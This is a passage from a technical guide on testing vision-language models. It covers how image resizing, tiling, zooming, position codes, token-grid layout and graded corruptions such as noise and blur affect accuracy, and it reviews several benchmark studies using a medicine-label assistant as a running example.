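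Dropping either condition removes the guarantee. In the researchers' data, splitting each image into a two-by-two grid without overlap would have cut through 9 to 19% of the targets. It is also easy to zoom out by accident. One tiling recipe rescales every drawing until the symbols are 44 pixels wide, then cuts it into tiles of 1,024 pixels. This raises S on the large drawing from 0.40 to about 1.4. But on a drawing of 2,489 by 1,301 pixels, it lowers S from 2.86 to 1.40, and GPT-5.4's recall fell from 1.00 to 0.75. The recipe lowered recall in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and data where symbols were already large.

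The monotonicity assumption held up well, with one exception. In a controlled test of eight models, 24 of 40 predicted orderings held with statistical significance and none was reversed. Four of 89 further comparisons were reversed, all with OpenAI models given larger images than the researchers' standard input. On 14 large drawings, GPT-5.6's high-resolution mode used more tokens per symbol, but its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, fell from 0.89 to 0.33. More pixels can therefore worsen a model's performance even though they remove no detail. Shi and colleagues advise comparing a few calls on the same region at different token counts before relying on a new mode.

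The rule based on these conditions is to cut the image into overlapping views with S at 1.5, or at the whole image's own S if that is higher. It raised recall significantly in five of ten combinations of model and data. Gemini 3.8's recall on architectural drawings rose from 0.62 to 0.90, but GPT-6.1 had little to gain because it had already found 97% of the symbols. The rule used 3.1 to 8.6 times as many tokens as sending the whole image. The proof doesn't cover false reports, and an object in an overlap can appear twice in the results, but precision still rose significantly in six of the ten combinations.

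### Tiles and zooms on real photographs

Drawings contain many copies of one symbol, but a question about a photograph usually concerns one or two objects. Vohra and Xu took 601 multiple-choice questions from three public collections:

- V*Bench supplied 191 questions about the attributes and positions of small objects in everyday scenes. Its images average 2,246 by 1,583 pixels, according to *BVS* (2026).
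- HR-Bench 8K supplied 150 questions, half about single objects and half about several. Its images average 7,431 by 5,358 pixels.
- MME-RealWorld supplied 260 questions about aerial, satellite and monitoring images.

HR-Bench also has a 4K release. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) notes that both releases contain the same 800 questions, so a good result on one only weakly confirms a good result on the other.

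Vohra and Xu added an option to every question stating that the image doesn't show enough detail. They marked a question wrong if the model chose this option or if the photograph was rejected. They sent each question with the whole photograph, with an overview followed by four or nine overlapping tiles, and with a two-step zoom. In the zoom, the model first names the region it needs, then receives the overview and that region cut from the original. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its tile results use nine tiles for photographs at least 4,000 pixels long and four for the rest.

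| Model | Whole photograph | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

Tiles added 11.1 to 14.5 points for Claude and Gemini, while raising Gemini's resolution setting to its maximum added only 3.7 to 5.5. OpenAI's gains were larger, mostly because fewer photographs were rejected. The default setting rejected 215 of them, and Sol scored 79.0% on the ones it received. The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as tiles.

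On Claude, the car's S is 0.20 in the whole photograph, about 0.55 in one of nine tiles, and 0.71 in a crop small enough that it isn't shrunk. To raise S to 1.5, a tester would have to enlarge the car to 42 pixels. Covering the entire photograph at that magnification would take at least 270,000 tokens, compared with 4,740 for sending it whole. The two-step zoom avoids most of that token use, but it depends on the model choosing the right region from an overview in which the car is barely visible. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave a usable region for only 87% of the questions.

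Tiles must do more than undo the shrinking. Claude received 304 of the 601 photographs at full size, and on those, tiles still added 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet. Tiling didn't change S for these photographs, because Claude's service doesn't enlarge small images. It didn't reduce the load either, since the overview and all the tiles went into one call. Vohra and Xu suggest that tiles also help because the object fills more of a tile than of the whole photograph.

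### What models answer when the detail is lost

Vohra and Xu treated a detail as lost when a model answered correctly with tiles but incorrectly with the whole photograph. This definition also includes some answers that changed by chance. Depending on the model, between 8 and 37 answers changed in the opposite direction, from correct with the whole photograph to incorrect with tiles.

Claude and Gemini both chose the "can't tell" option in about half of the lost-detail cases. In the other half, Claude usually stated a confidence below 70 out of 100, while Gemini always stated at least 70, so Gemini gave many more confident wrong answers.

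An app can send Claude the whole photograph first and follow with tiles only if the reply is unsure. This keeps accuracy within 1.4 points of always using tiles, with 62 to 70% as many image tokens. With Gemini, the same method is 2.7 to 3.7 points less accurate than always using tiles, because Gemini's replies flag fewer of the lost details.

### A readable letter is not yet an answerable question

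Predicting the loss before making any call would be cheaper. Vohra and Xu built a check that used the picture's dimensions, the service's resizing rule and the readable size from the eye exam to work out whether a detail 16 pixels tall would still be readable. If so, the check sent the whole photograph. Otherwise it chose a higher setting, tiles or a zoom.

With the check, Claude and Gemini received at least 96% of the photographs whole and scored 11 to 14 points lower than with tiles. Even on a photograph of 7,680 by 4,320 pixels, the smallest readable size in the eye exam was about 14 pixels or less, so a 16-pixel detail nearly always passed. But being able to read a detail of that size wasn't enough to answer the questions. In V*Bench, the only one of the three collections that marks the objects, the median target is 36 pixels across its shorter side, yet tiles still added 8 to 18 points.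 Lowering the check's threshold from 16 to 8 pixels recovered about half of the gain from tiles for Claude.

Shi and colleagues' measure helps explain the failure. A detail 16 pixels tall in an 8,000 by 6,000 photograph has an S of 0.16 on Claude, about a tenth of the 1.5 that their rule aims for. Haiku could read half the codes when capitals were about that tall, while Shi and colleagues' models needed an S between just under 0.3 and 1.28 to find half the targets. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different models and tasks, but the tasks account for much of the gap. The eye exam had a plain background and a red ring marking the place, whereas the drawings required the model to find every copy of a symbol among look-alikes and report where each one was. The readable size is also a low standard, because the model still misreads half the codes at that size.

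A third study, *The Last Visible Pixel* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap within one set of pictures. Its benchmark, FineSightBench, shows letters, shapes and objects from 4 to 48 pixels on a canvas of 448 by 448 pixels, a canvas size chosen because many open models work at similar resolutions. The models got no better at recognising single targets above about 12 pixels, but they remained unreliable at counting targets or putting them in order even at larger sizes. A medicine-label assistant may therefore read a single expiry date correctly and still fail to say which of six strips expires first.

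### When tiles cut objects apart

Zooming in can also remove information that the question needs. *Look Before You Zoom* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of showing a picture to several open models. The first sends the whole picture, the second searches for relevant patches and enlarges them, and the third makes a single crop around the area that receives most of the model's attention. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-VL-2B. GQA contains questions about everyday scenes, and TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs. The researchers sorted the GQA questions by object size.

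| Questions | Whole picture | Enlarged patches | Attention crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V*Bench | 64.2 | 78.9 | 57.7 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 54.1 | 70.9 | 52.3 |
| GQA, medium objects | 66.7 | 64.6 | 62.0 |
| GQA, large objects | 72.5 | 70.1 | 67.0 |
| TextVQA | 75.0 | 64.8 | 72.7 |

Enlarged patches helped with small objects but hurt with larger ones, because a patch may show only part of a large object or leave out its surroundings. The loss on large objects was small, but two of the three other models had a similar loss. The loss on TextVQA was larger but is less certain, because it was measured on 128 questions and the other three models improved slightly on them.

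These losses are consistent with the proof about safe splitting. Its second condition requires every object to fit whole inside a view, and an object that fills half the picture can't fit into a ninth of it. The proof also covers only questions that have a separate answer for each object, which excludes "Is the box to the left of the bottle?" because the answer depends on two objects that may be in different tiles. Sending an overview with the tiles, as Vohra and Xu did, lets the model see the large objects whole and how the picture is laid out.

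### A procedure for testers

1. Save the file that the app sends to the service and note its dimensions, because the app may already have shrunk the photograph.
2. Work out what the service does to that file. Anthropic publishes code for this, and OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* applies that company's resizing rules to any dimensions. Compare the predicted token count with the count on the bill. Claude's service can also return an error instead of shrinking a picture silently, which is useful during a test.
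3. Measure the smallest details that matter in a sample of real photographs and calculate S for each. Expiry-date digits 12 pixels tall in a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels reach a newer Claude model 6.6 pixels tall, with an S of 0.24.
4. Run an eye exam with the same model, settings and picture sizes as the app. The result is a lower limit. If the details in real photographs are smaller than the readable size, whole photographs will fail, and there is no need for a more elaborate test.
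5. Repeat the test with the real task, using a series of sizes that goes well beyond the readable size. For the label assistant, this means photographing known expiry dates from several distances. Look for the size at which accuracy stops improving, not the size at which it passes half.
6. Keep the scale fixed and add more packages to the scene. If accuracy falls, the load is too high, and a higher resolution setting alone won't fix it.
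7. Ask each question with the whole photograph, with tiles and an overview, and with a two-step zoom. Make sure that no tile zooms out and that the overlap is at least as wide as the largest detail the model has to read. Count the answers that change from wrong to correct and those that change from correct to wrong, since the second number shows how much of the first could be chance.
8. For answers that only the tiles got right, record what the model replied to the whole photograph and how confident it was. If most of those replies were unsure, the app can use them as a signal to zoom in. If many were confident, it should zoom in every time a question depends on a small detail.
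9. Check the service's other limits before using tiles in the app. Anthropic's *Vision* sets a maximum of 8,000 pixels per side and a stricter one for requests with more than 20 images. An overview with nine tiles makes ten images, so a conversation that resends three such photographs is over that threshold.
10. Repeat steps 2 and 4 whenever the model, the setting or the vendor's documentation changes.

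## Testing images whose size or shape differs from training

GPT-5.6's results on large drawings showed that a model can do worse even when the image loses no detail. An image with everything the question needs can still reach the model at a size, shape or layout that was rare in training. Objects may then appear at an unfamiliar size, positions may fall on an unfamiliar grid, or the borders between patches or tiles may land in new places.

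### Why objects look larger in training

*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) describes a mismatch in the size of objects between training and testing image classifiers. To vary the examples, training software commonly cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Testing software resizes the whole photograph and takes the central square. The rectangle usually covers only part of the photograph, so the same object looks larger in training than in testing.

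For a square photograph, let σ be the side of the rectangle as a fraction of the photograph's side. Resizing the rectangle to the training size makes objects 1/σ times as large as resizing the whole photograph would. Testing software typically resizes the photograph to about 1.15 times the training size before taking the central square, so

size in testing / size in training = 1.15 × σ.

If the rectangle covers a quarter of the photograph, σ is 0.5 and the object is 0.57 times as large in testing as in training. With the usual settings, this ratio averages about 0.80.

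The simplest correction is to test at a larger size. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained at 224 pixels, scored 77.0% at 224 pixels, 78.4% at 288 and 76.6% at 448. To check whether the gain came from the extra detail in a larger image, the researchers trained another version on random crops that didn't change the scale. Its best listed score was only 0.6 points above its score at 224 pixels, which suggests that most of the original gain came from matching object sizes.

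Larger pictures also disturb the classifier's last layers, which average its features over a 7 by 7 grid at 224 pixels and a 14 by 14 grid at 448. Retraining only those layers at the new size raised the best score to 79.0%, at 384 pixels. Apparent size may matter for VLMs too. Vohra and Xu found that tiles helped Claude even with photographs it received at full size.

### Position codes on an unfamiliar grid

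Most VLM encoders attach a position code to each patch to mark its place in the picture. Early vision transformers learned one code for each place in a fixed grid. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel square has 196 places and a 448-pixel square has 784. If a model was trained on the smaller size, software has to interpolate between its 196 codes to cover the larger grid.

Another early design learned a separate code for every combination of row and column. In *Patch n' Pack* (2023), Dehghani, Mustafa and colleagues report that it did poorly on images larger than those it was trained on, probably because training had never covered many of the combinations. They instead had their model learn separate codes for rows and columns, and trained it on images of many sizes in their original proportions. It matched or beat models trained at a single size, even when tested at that size.

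Current encoders build on this approach. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training an encoder on images of varied sizes, using both interpolated and rotary position codes. Rotary codes rotate each patch's numbers by an angle that depends on its row and column, so the comparison between two patches depends on the distance between them. Positions beyond the training range can still cause problems. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) reports that squeezing them back into that range only partly helps rotary codes.

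Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, measured how much answers depend on these codes. In three VLMs, they gave each patch the code of its mirror-image position and left the pixels unchanged. On left-right questions, 84 to 93% of the answers then matched the model's answers to flipped images. These questions have only two possible answers, so any disturbance that changes the answer counts as a match, and shifting the codes by half the grid also changed most answers. But the codes do carry direction, because random rearrangements of them changed the answer more often when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points.

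It is less certain whether large pictures weaken the position codes in practice. In *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL for the coordinates of buttons and icons in large screenshots. When they shuffled the position codes, the model's answers clustered in a few places. Its errors on large screenshots with normal codes clustered in a similar way, which they attribute to weakened codes. However, the targets covered only 0.07% of the screen on average, so the errors may have clustered because the targets were too small for the model to detect.

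### Borders in new places

The position of patch borders can affect how easily a detail is recovered. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 512-by-512-pixel pictures of coloured grids and encoders with 16-by-16-pixel patches. The researchers trained a small network to read the cells' colours from the encoder's output. Accuracy generally fell as the cells got smaller, but it peaked for grids of 32 by 32 cells, where each cell fills exactly one patch, and again at 48 by 48. It dipped at 64 by 64, where every cell touches a patch border. Grids with a slightly different number of cells did better because some of their cells lay entirely inside a patch.

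Tile borders are further apart but can cut through whole words and objects. *Mini-Monkey* (2024) calls the resulting errors the "semantic sawtooth effect" and finds them more noticeable in small models.

### What a sweep of sizes measures

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,200 questions at 12 picture sizes. The researchers started with pictures more than 1,344 pixels on each side and shrank them to sizes with a long side of 112 to 1,344 pixels, in steps of 112. They measured instability by adding up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, whether up or down, a total they call the absolute continuous error (ACE).

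A model that improves steadily with size also has a high ACE, because every gain adds to it. The last column of the table is ACE minus the overall rise in accuracy between the smallest and largest sizes, which leaves only the changes from accuracy falling and recovering. Accuracy is in percent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy at 112 pixels | Accuracy at 1,344 pixels | ACE | ACE minus overall rise |
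|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 22.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 56.7 | 15.7 | 1.3 |
| InternVL-2.5 | 40.3 | 55.6 | 17.0 | 1.7 |
| Kimi-VL | 36.9 | 57.3 | 22.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 59.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 33.3 | 40.4 | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0 | 53.8 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 59.9 | 29.9 | 6.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models that process pictures at their original size, such as Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, are less stable than models that cut them into tiles, such as LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL-2.5. The last column barely supports this, since Kimi-VL's figure is lower than LLaVA-OneVision's. Even Qwen2.5-VL's 6.2 points come from two drops, of 2.1 and 1.0 points, which are small enough to be chance with 1,200 questions. ACE here mostly reflects how much detail the shrinking removed.

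A control in the same study supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 53.2% on 448-pixel pictures, 55.3% when they were placed on 896-pixel blank canvases, and 52.5% on 1,344-pixel canvases. It scored 59.8% on real 896-pixel pictures, so the added detail raised accuracy about three times as much as the best canvas did. However, *Res-Bench* doesn't report changes in individual answers, which average accuracy can hide.

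### Enlarging and padding

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions about pictures. They kept the pictures' detail but either enlarged them or put them on a larger white canvas, at 1.5 to 6 times the original size. They counted how many of the answers that were correct for the original pictures stayed correct. The table gives this percentage for four of the models, averaged over the sizes, with the picture in the centre of the canvas.

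| Model | Enlarged | White border on all sides | White strips on two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.1 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3 | 86.6 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 77.7 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 89.0 | 70.7 | 52.1 |

Pixtral handled enlargement best and strips worst, while Qwen3-VL-8B handled enlargement worst, so a tester who tried only one of these changes could rank the models wrongly. Saxena and colleagues also found that resampling, which includes enlargement, was among the more damaging changes.

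Strips did more harm than a full border despite adding fewer blank tokens, so the number of blank tokens can't be the main cause. Schild and de Melo infer that the long, narrow shape pushes position codes outside their trained range. But they didn't alter the codes directly, and a long image also gets a different tile layout in models such as Llama.

The changes also corrected 29 to 49% of the originally wrong answers, depending on the model and the change. Schild and de Melo take this as evidence that many errors come from how models divide the picture. Some of these corrections must be luck. A model guessing at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten independent tries, so a single correct answer among many versions of a picture shows little.

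### When one pixel changes the answer

In models with variable resolution, there are often certain image sizes at which one more pixel adds a row of tokens or changes the number of tiles. Touvron and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2019. When they enlarged test images one pixel at a time, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped at multiples of 32 pixels, where its internal grid changed size.

Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, tested seven VLMs at these thresholds. For each question, they made two pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair differed by one pixel in height or width, but only one pair crossed a threshold. They counted a flip when a model answered correctly for one picture in a pair and wrongly for the other. The flip rate was 5.6 points higher on average for pairs that crossed a threshold, and 7.3 points higher on questions about scanned documents.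 These pairs flipped more often in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, although some combinations contained only a few dozen questions.

Resizing also changes the pixels slightly. To separate this effect from that of the layout, the researchers forced four of the models to process the same picture with each layout, then changed the picture while keeping the layout. Changing the layout caused 3.6 to 7.9 points more flips than changing the picture.

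They then examined 300 errors that a different layout could correct. They asked the model to read the relevant part of the picture from the same internal representation that had produced the wrong answer, with a hint about the field or its location if necessary. It read the complete answer in 178 cases, or 59%. In one example, MiniCPM answered "1" to a question about a picture, but read "24" below the name "LOPEZ" when told where to look.

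An experiment on LLaVA-NeXT suggests why. The researchers blocked the text's access to the image tokens showing the answer. After subtracting the effect of blocking the same number of other tokens, this changed 82% of answers under the layout that gave correct answers but only 39% under the layout that gave wrong ones. When the researchers told the model what to read, blocking had about the same effect under both layouts. The layout that gave wrong answers seems to weaken the link between the question and the right part of the picture, even when the detail is still there.

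### A test for the label assistant

Testers can use the Gemma 4 resizing rule to calculate in advance the image size at which a picture loses a row of tokens. At a limit of 280 tokens, a photograph of 3,733 by 3,000 pixels becomes 864 by 720, or 18 columns and 15 rows of tokens. If the photograph is one pixel wider, its scaled height falls from just above 720 to just below it, and the software rounds it down to 672, which removes one row.

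Suppose a tester takes 200 label photographs with strength digits 100 pixels tall and crops the background to each of these sizes. The digits are 24 pixels tall when they reach the model in the 15-row version and 22.4 pixels tall in the 14-row version, so both should be easy to read. The tester also needs a copy of each photograph that loses detail but keeps the layout, which they can make by shrinking the photograph to 373 by 300 pixels and enlarging it again. Shrinking it only to half size would not work, because the model's own resizing already removes more detail than that. The results below are invented.

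| Copy | Token grid | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,733 × 3,000 (reference) | 18 × 15 | | | 170 |
| One pixel narrower | 18 × 15 | 4 | 3 | 169 |
| One pixel wider | 18 × 14 | 16 | 14 | 168 |
| Shrunk to 373 × 300, then enlarged to the reference size | 18 × 15 | 34 | 4 | 140 |

With the extra pixel, 15% of the answers flipped, although average accuracy fell only from 85% to 84%. With the narrower copy, 3.5% flipped, which is 11.5 points lower, with a 95% margin of roughly 6 points either way. Changing the layout turned about as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, while removing detail mostly turned right answers wrong. The tester should also send the reference copy twice, because some services give different answers to identical requests.

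The next step is to test a wider range of sizes and shapes, using enlargements, a white border on all sides, and strips on two sides. Their effect depends on the service. Gemma 4's software fits every picture to the same token limit, so enlarging a photograph without changing its proportions does not change the grid. A border that doubles the picture's width and height halves the digits to 12 pixels, so errors could come from lost detail or from the changed layout. The tester should calculate the digits' size after resizing for each copy, and attribute errors to the layout only if the digits are still well above the size at which accuracy stops improving.

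For each answer that changes from right to wrong, the tester can send the same copy again and ask the model to transcribe the line that gives the strength. If the model reads "850 mg" correctly after answering "500 mg", the detail reached the model and a higher resolution setting may not help. If the model misreads the line, the detail may be missing, and the tester can next try a close crop of the digits.

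## Making graded corruptions of images

The label assistant's register includes photographs blurred by a moving hand or taken in a dim bedroom. These faults vary in degree, so a tester needs to know how accuracy changes as they get worse. In a graded corruption test, the tester takes pictures with known answers, uses software to damage copies of them at several strengths, and asks the same questions about every copy. The strength setting of a corruption is called its severity.

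### Building the test

The tester writes each corruption as a function that takes a picture, a severity and a random seed, and returns a damaged copy. The seed is a number that fixes the function's random choices, such as the pattern of grain. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena and colleagues compute a separate seed from each picture's place in the list, so every model receives the same damaged copies but the grain differs from picture to picture. A single shared seed would repeat one pattern on every picture of the same size, and a quirk of that pattern could affect all the results.

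The questions, answer options and model settings stay the same for every copy. A separate run on undamaged pictures gives the clean accuracy, and another with the pictures removed shows how many questions the model can answer from the language prior or by luck. The difference between these two scores is the visual gain. If the gain is only 10 points, even completely destroying the pictures will lower accuracy by only about 10 points, so a small drop on that test doesn't show that the model is robust to damage.

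Someone should also look at copies from each severity level before testing any model, because the recorded answer may no longer be right or the image may no longer show it.

### The original recipe

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for these tests. To make ImageNet-C, they applied 15 types of corruption to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection labelled by object:

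- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the collection. Real damage varies even at one intensity, so the functions add variation where possible. For example, each foggy picture has its own fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because they wanted to measure how classifiers handle damage that was absent from their training data. They also supplied one extra type per group for experiments.

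The stored pictures are lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture with added noise also has slight compression damage. The project's instructions, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend using these files instead of running the functions again, so that everyone tests the same pictures. A tester studying one fault at a time can save the copies as PNG files, which lose no image data.

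### Noise and blur in detail

The software library YAMLE includes an adapted version of the ImageNet-C code. Its function for Gaussian noise puts brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and computes

new value = clip(old value + n),

where n is a random number drawn separately for each pixel and colour from a bell curve centred on zero. "Clip" sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The standard deviation of n is 0.08 at severity 1 and rises through 0.12, 0.18 and 0.26 to 0.38 at severity 5.

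Gaussian blur, one of the extra types, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A pixel at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d² / 2σ²), where σ sets the width of the blur. The five severities use a σ of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 pixels. To see what this does to print, take a long black stroke w pixels wide on white paper. After blurring, the middle of the stroke keeps a share of its contrast equal to

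erf(w / (2√2 × σ)),

which is the share of a bell curve that lies within w/2 of its centre. For a stroke 6 pixels wide, this is 99.7% at a σ of 1, 68% at 3 and 38% at 6. Neighbouring strokes also spread into each other, so digits can merge while each stroke is still fairly dark.

### Why the order of operations matters

ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A phone photograph is much larger, so the service shrinks it first. If it does this by averaging blocks of pixels, much of the noise cancels out, because noise makes some pixels in a block too bright and others too dark. Averaging k pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √k.

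At a limit of 280 tokens, the 4,000 by 3,000 pixel photograph from the Gemma 4 example shrinks to 912 by 672 pixels. Each new pixel averages 19.6 old ones, which reduces the noise by a factor of 4.4. At 1,120 tokens, each new pixel averages 4.9 old ones, and the noise falls by a factor of 2.2. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the image that reaches the model, ignoring clipping.

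| ImageNet-C severity | Added after resizing | Added before resizing to 1,120 tokens | Added before resizing to 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

When noise is added to a full-size photograph that the model receives as 280 tokens, the strongest noise level in ImageNet-C ends up about as strong as the weakest. A tester could then conclude that the model handles heavy noise well when it received only light noise.

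Because pixel values are clipped, noise can only darken white paper and lighten black ink. At severity 5, the average white falls to 0.85 and the average black rises to 0.15, so the print loses 30% of its contrast. Shrinking the image averages neighboring pixels, which doesn't restore the lost contrast.

Blur behaves differently because it has already mixed neighbouring pixels. Shrinking a blurred photograph reduces the blur and the digits by the same factor, so a 6-pixel-wide stroke blurred with a σ of 6 pixels keeps about 38% of its contrast after shrinking. If the tester shrinks the photograph first, the stroke is only 1.4 pixels wide, and the same blur leaves it with 9% of its contrast.

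Testers should apply corruptions in the order in which they occur in real use. For the label assistant, that means blurring the full-size photograph, adding noise, compressing it as the phone would, and then passing it through the app's own resizing. Noise added independently to each pixel still only roughly approximates a phone's grain, which spreads over neighbouring pixels and so survives shrinking better.

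### What VLM-RobustBench found

Saxena and colleagues ran their 49 types of change on two tests, MMMU-Pro and MMBench, which covers general perception. Counting the low, middle and high severities separately makes 133 settings, so with the clean and no-image runs, each model answered every question 135 times. To keep the total manageable, they used a fifth of each test, or 532 questions from MMMU-Pro and 869 from MMBench.

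Saxena and colleagues' first preprint covered 11 open models, nine of them in its main comparison. For the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they expanded this to 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the headline results were the same. The table gives the average accuracy drop, in percentage points, for the original nine models.

| Change | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
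|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (enlargement), high | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic distortion, high | 25.3 | 8.6 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, low | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Removal of all colour | 3.2 | 0.4 |

The drops are smaller on MMMU-Pro partly because the models rely less on its pictures. The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. One small model had a visual gain of 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro, and it scored higher with corrupted pictures than with clean ones in about three-quarters of the settings.

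High-severity upsampling lowered MMBench scores more than any other setting for all nine models, by between 26 and 34 points. Darkening pictures to a tenth of their brightness had far less effect, lowering scores by 1.6 points on average. This average is less certain than the other figures because the appendix gives a drop of 4.0 points for the three Qwen models, which is hard to reconcile with so low an average. But even 4.0 points is less than the 7.0 points those models lost to mild glass blur.

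Model families had different weaknesses. Strong shot noise, which imitates the grain of a dim photograph, lowered the scores of Gemma and InternVL models by over 12 points and those of Qwen and Molmo models by between 5 and 6. Larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

### What "low" and "high" mean

Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a weak predictor of difficulty, mainly because glass blur at low severity did more harm than darkening at high severity. But they set the severities separately for each type of corruption, so the labels only rank copies within a type. A comparison with YAMLE's version of the ImageNet-C settings shows how much the meaning of "high" varies.

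| Setting | ImageNet-C, severities 1 to 5 | *VLM-RobustBench*, low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 |
| JPEG quality (lower is worse) | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 50, 20 |
| Pixelation, share of width kept (lower is worse) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 |

The "high" settings for noise and JPEG compression in *VLM-RobustBench* fall between the two mildest ImageNet-C settings, while its "high" pixelation is harsher than ImageNet-C's strongest. This makes it less surprising that high compression lowered the Qwen models' scores by 0.3 points and high pixelation lowered them by 6.1.

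Within a corruption type, severity predicts harm. Across the nine models and 42 graded types, the number of MMBench accuracy drops above 10 points rose from 2 at low severity to 9 at middle and 38 at high. Saxena and colleagues emphasise that the drops did not increase in order of severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro. If severity had no effect, about 83% of cases would fail this test, because only one of the six possible orders of three drops is correct. Many of the failures are probably chance, since most mild corruptions changed accuracy by a point or less, which is within the margin of error for 869 questions. The researchers argue that fixed seeds rule out sampling variation, but the seeds fix only how the images are corrupted, and a different fifth of the questions could still give a different order.

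The two most striking corruptions also have incomplete descriptions. For upsampling, the appendix lists scales of 1.5, 3 and 6 and the word "interpolation", but not whether the function crops the enlarged picture back to its original size. Cropping at a scale of 6 would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene and make most questions unanswerable, while passing on the whole enlarged picture would remove nothing. Gemma 3's result suggests cropping. In its standard mode, the model resizes every picture to 896 by 896 pixels, so enlargement alone should barely change what its encoder receives, yet its accuracy fell by 32 points. Qwen3-VL-8B's result fits either explanation. The model lost 36% of its correct answers, and Schild and de Melo found an average loss of 32% for the same model with enlarged pictures that kept the whole scene.

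Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. The ImageNet-C function blurs the picture slightly, swaps pixels at random with near neighbours, and blurs it again. From severity 1 to 5, the blur's σ rises from 0.7 to 1.5 pixels and the maximum swapping distance from 1 pixel to 4. Saxena and colleagues list only σ, at 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 pixels. The drops they report shrink as severity rises, from 9.8 points to 8.3 and 7.1 for InternVL models, and from 7.0 to 5.6 and 4.1 for Qwen models. If the swapping distance stayed the same while σ rose, the second blur would have smoothed away more of the scrambling at each step. The "high" copies might then be easier to read than the "low" ones, and the shrinking drops would come from the settings rather than the models.

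Flipping an image can change the correct answer to a question about it. If the recorded answer is "right", a horizontal flip makes "left" correct, and a vertical flip swaps "above" and "below" in the same way. Saxena and colleagues scored flipped pictures against the original answers, so some of the 6.9 and 10.3 points come from correct answers marked wrong. Inverting the colours likewise changes the answers to questions about colour. Testers who use such changes should correct the recorded answers or leave those questions out.

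Elastic distortion is better evidence for the researchers' claim that VLMs are "spatially fragile", because it stretches and squeezes small regions but leaves nearly the whole scene in view and most of the correct answers unchanged. The researchers suspect that it disturbs the patches the encoder works with, but they didn't test this.

### Setting severity by effect

Testers can set a corruption's severity by appearance, choosing strengths that look mild, moderate and strong, or they can raise the strength until accuracy falls by a chosen amount. Bhutani and colleagues needed the second method for their experiment on restoring image tokens, because comparing blur, noise and darkness would have meant little if one of them had done far more damage than the others.

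Bhutani and colleagues set the target at a drop of 15 points. For each combination of model, question set and corruption, they tried the four strongest of eight severities on 200 questions and kept the mildest one that reached the target. If none did, they kept the strongest and marked it as falling short. They then measured the drop on all the questions and accepted the combination if 15 points was within the margin of error of the measured drop. Of 57 combinations, 47 passed. One combination had a drop above 30 points, which they flagged but kept.

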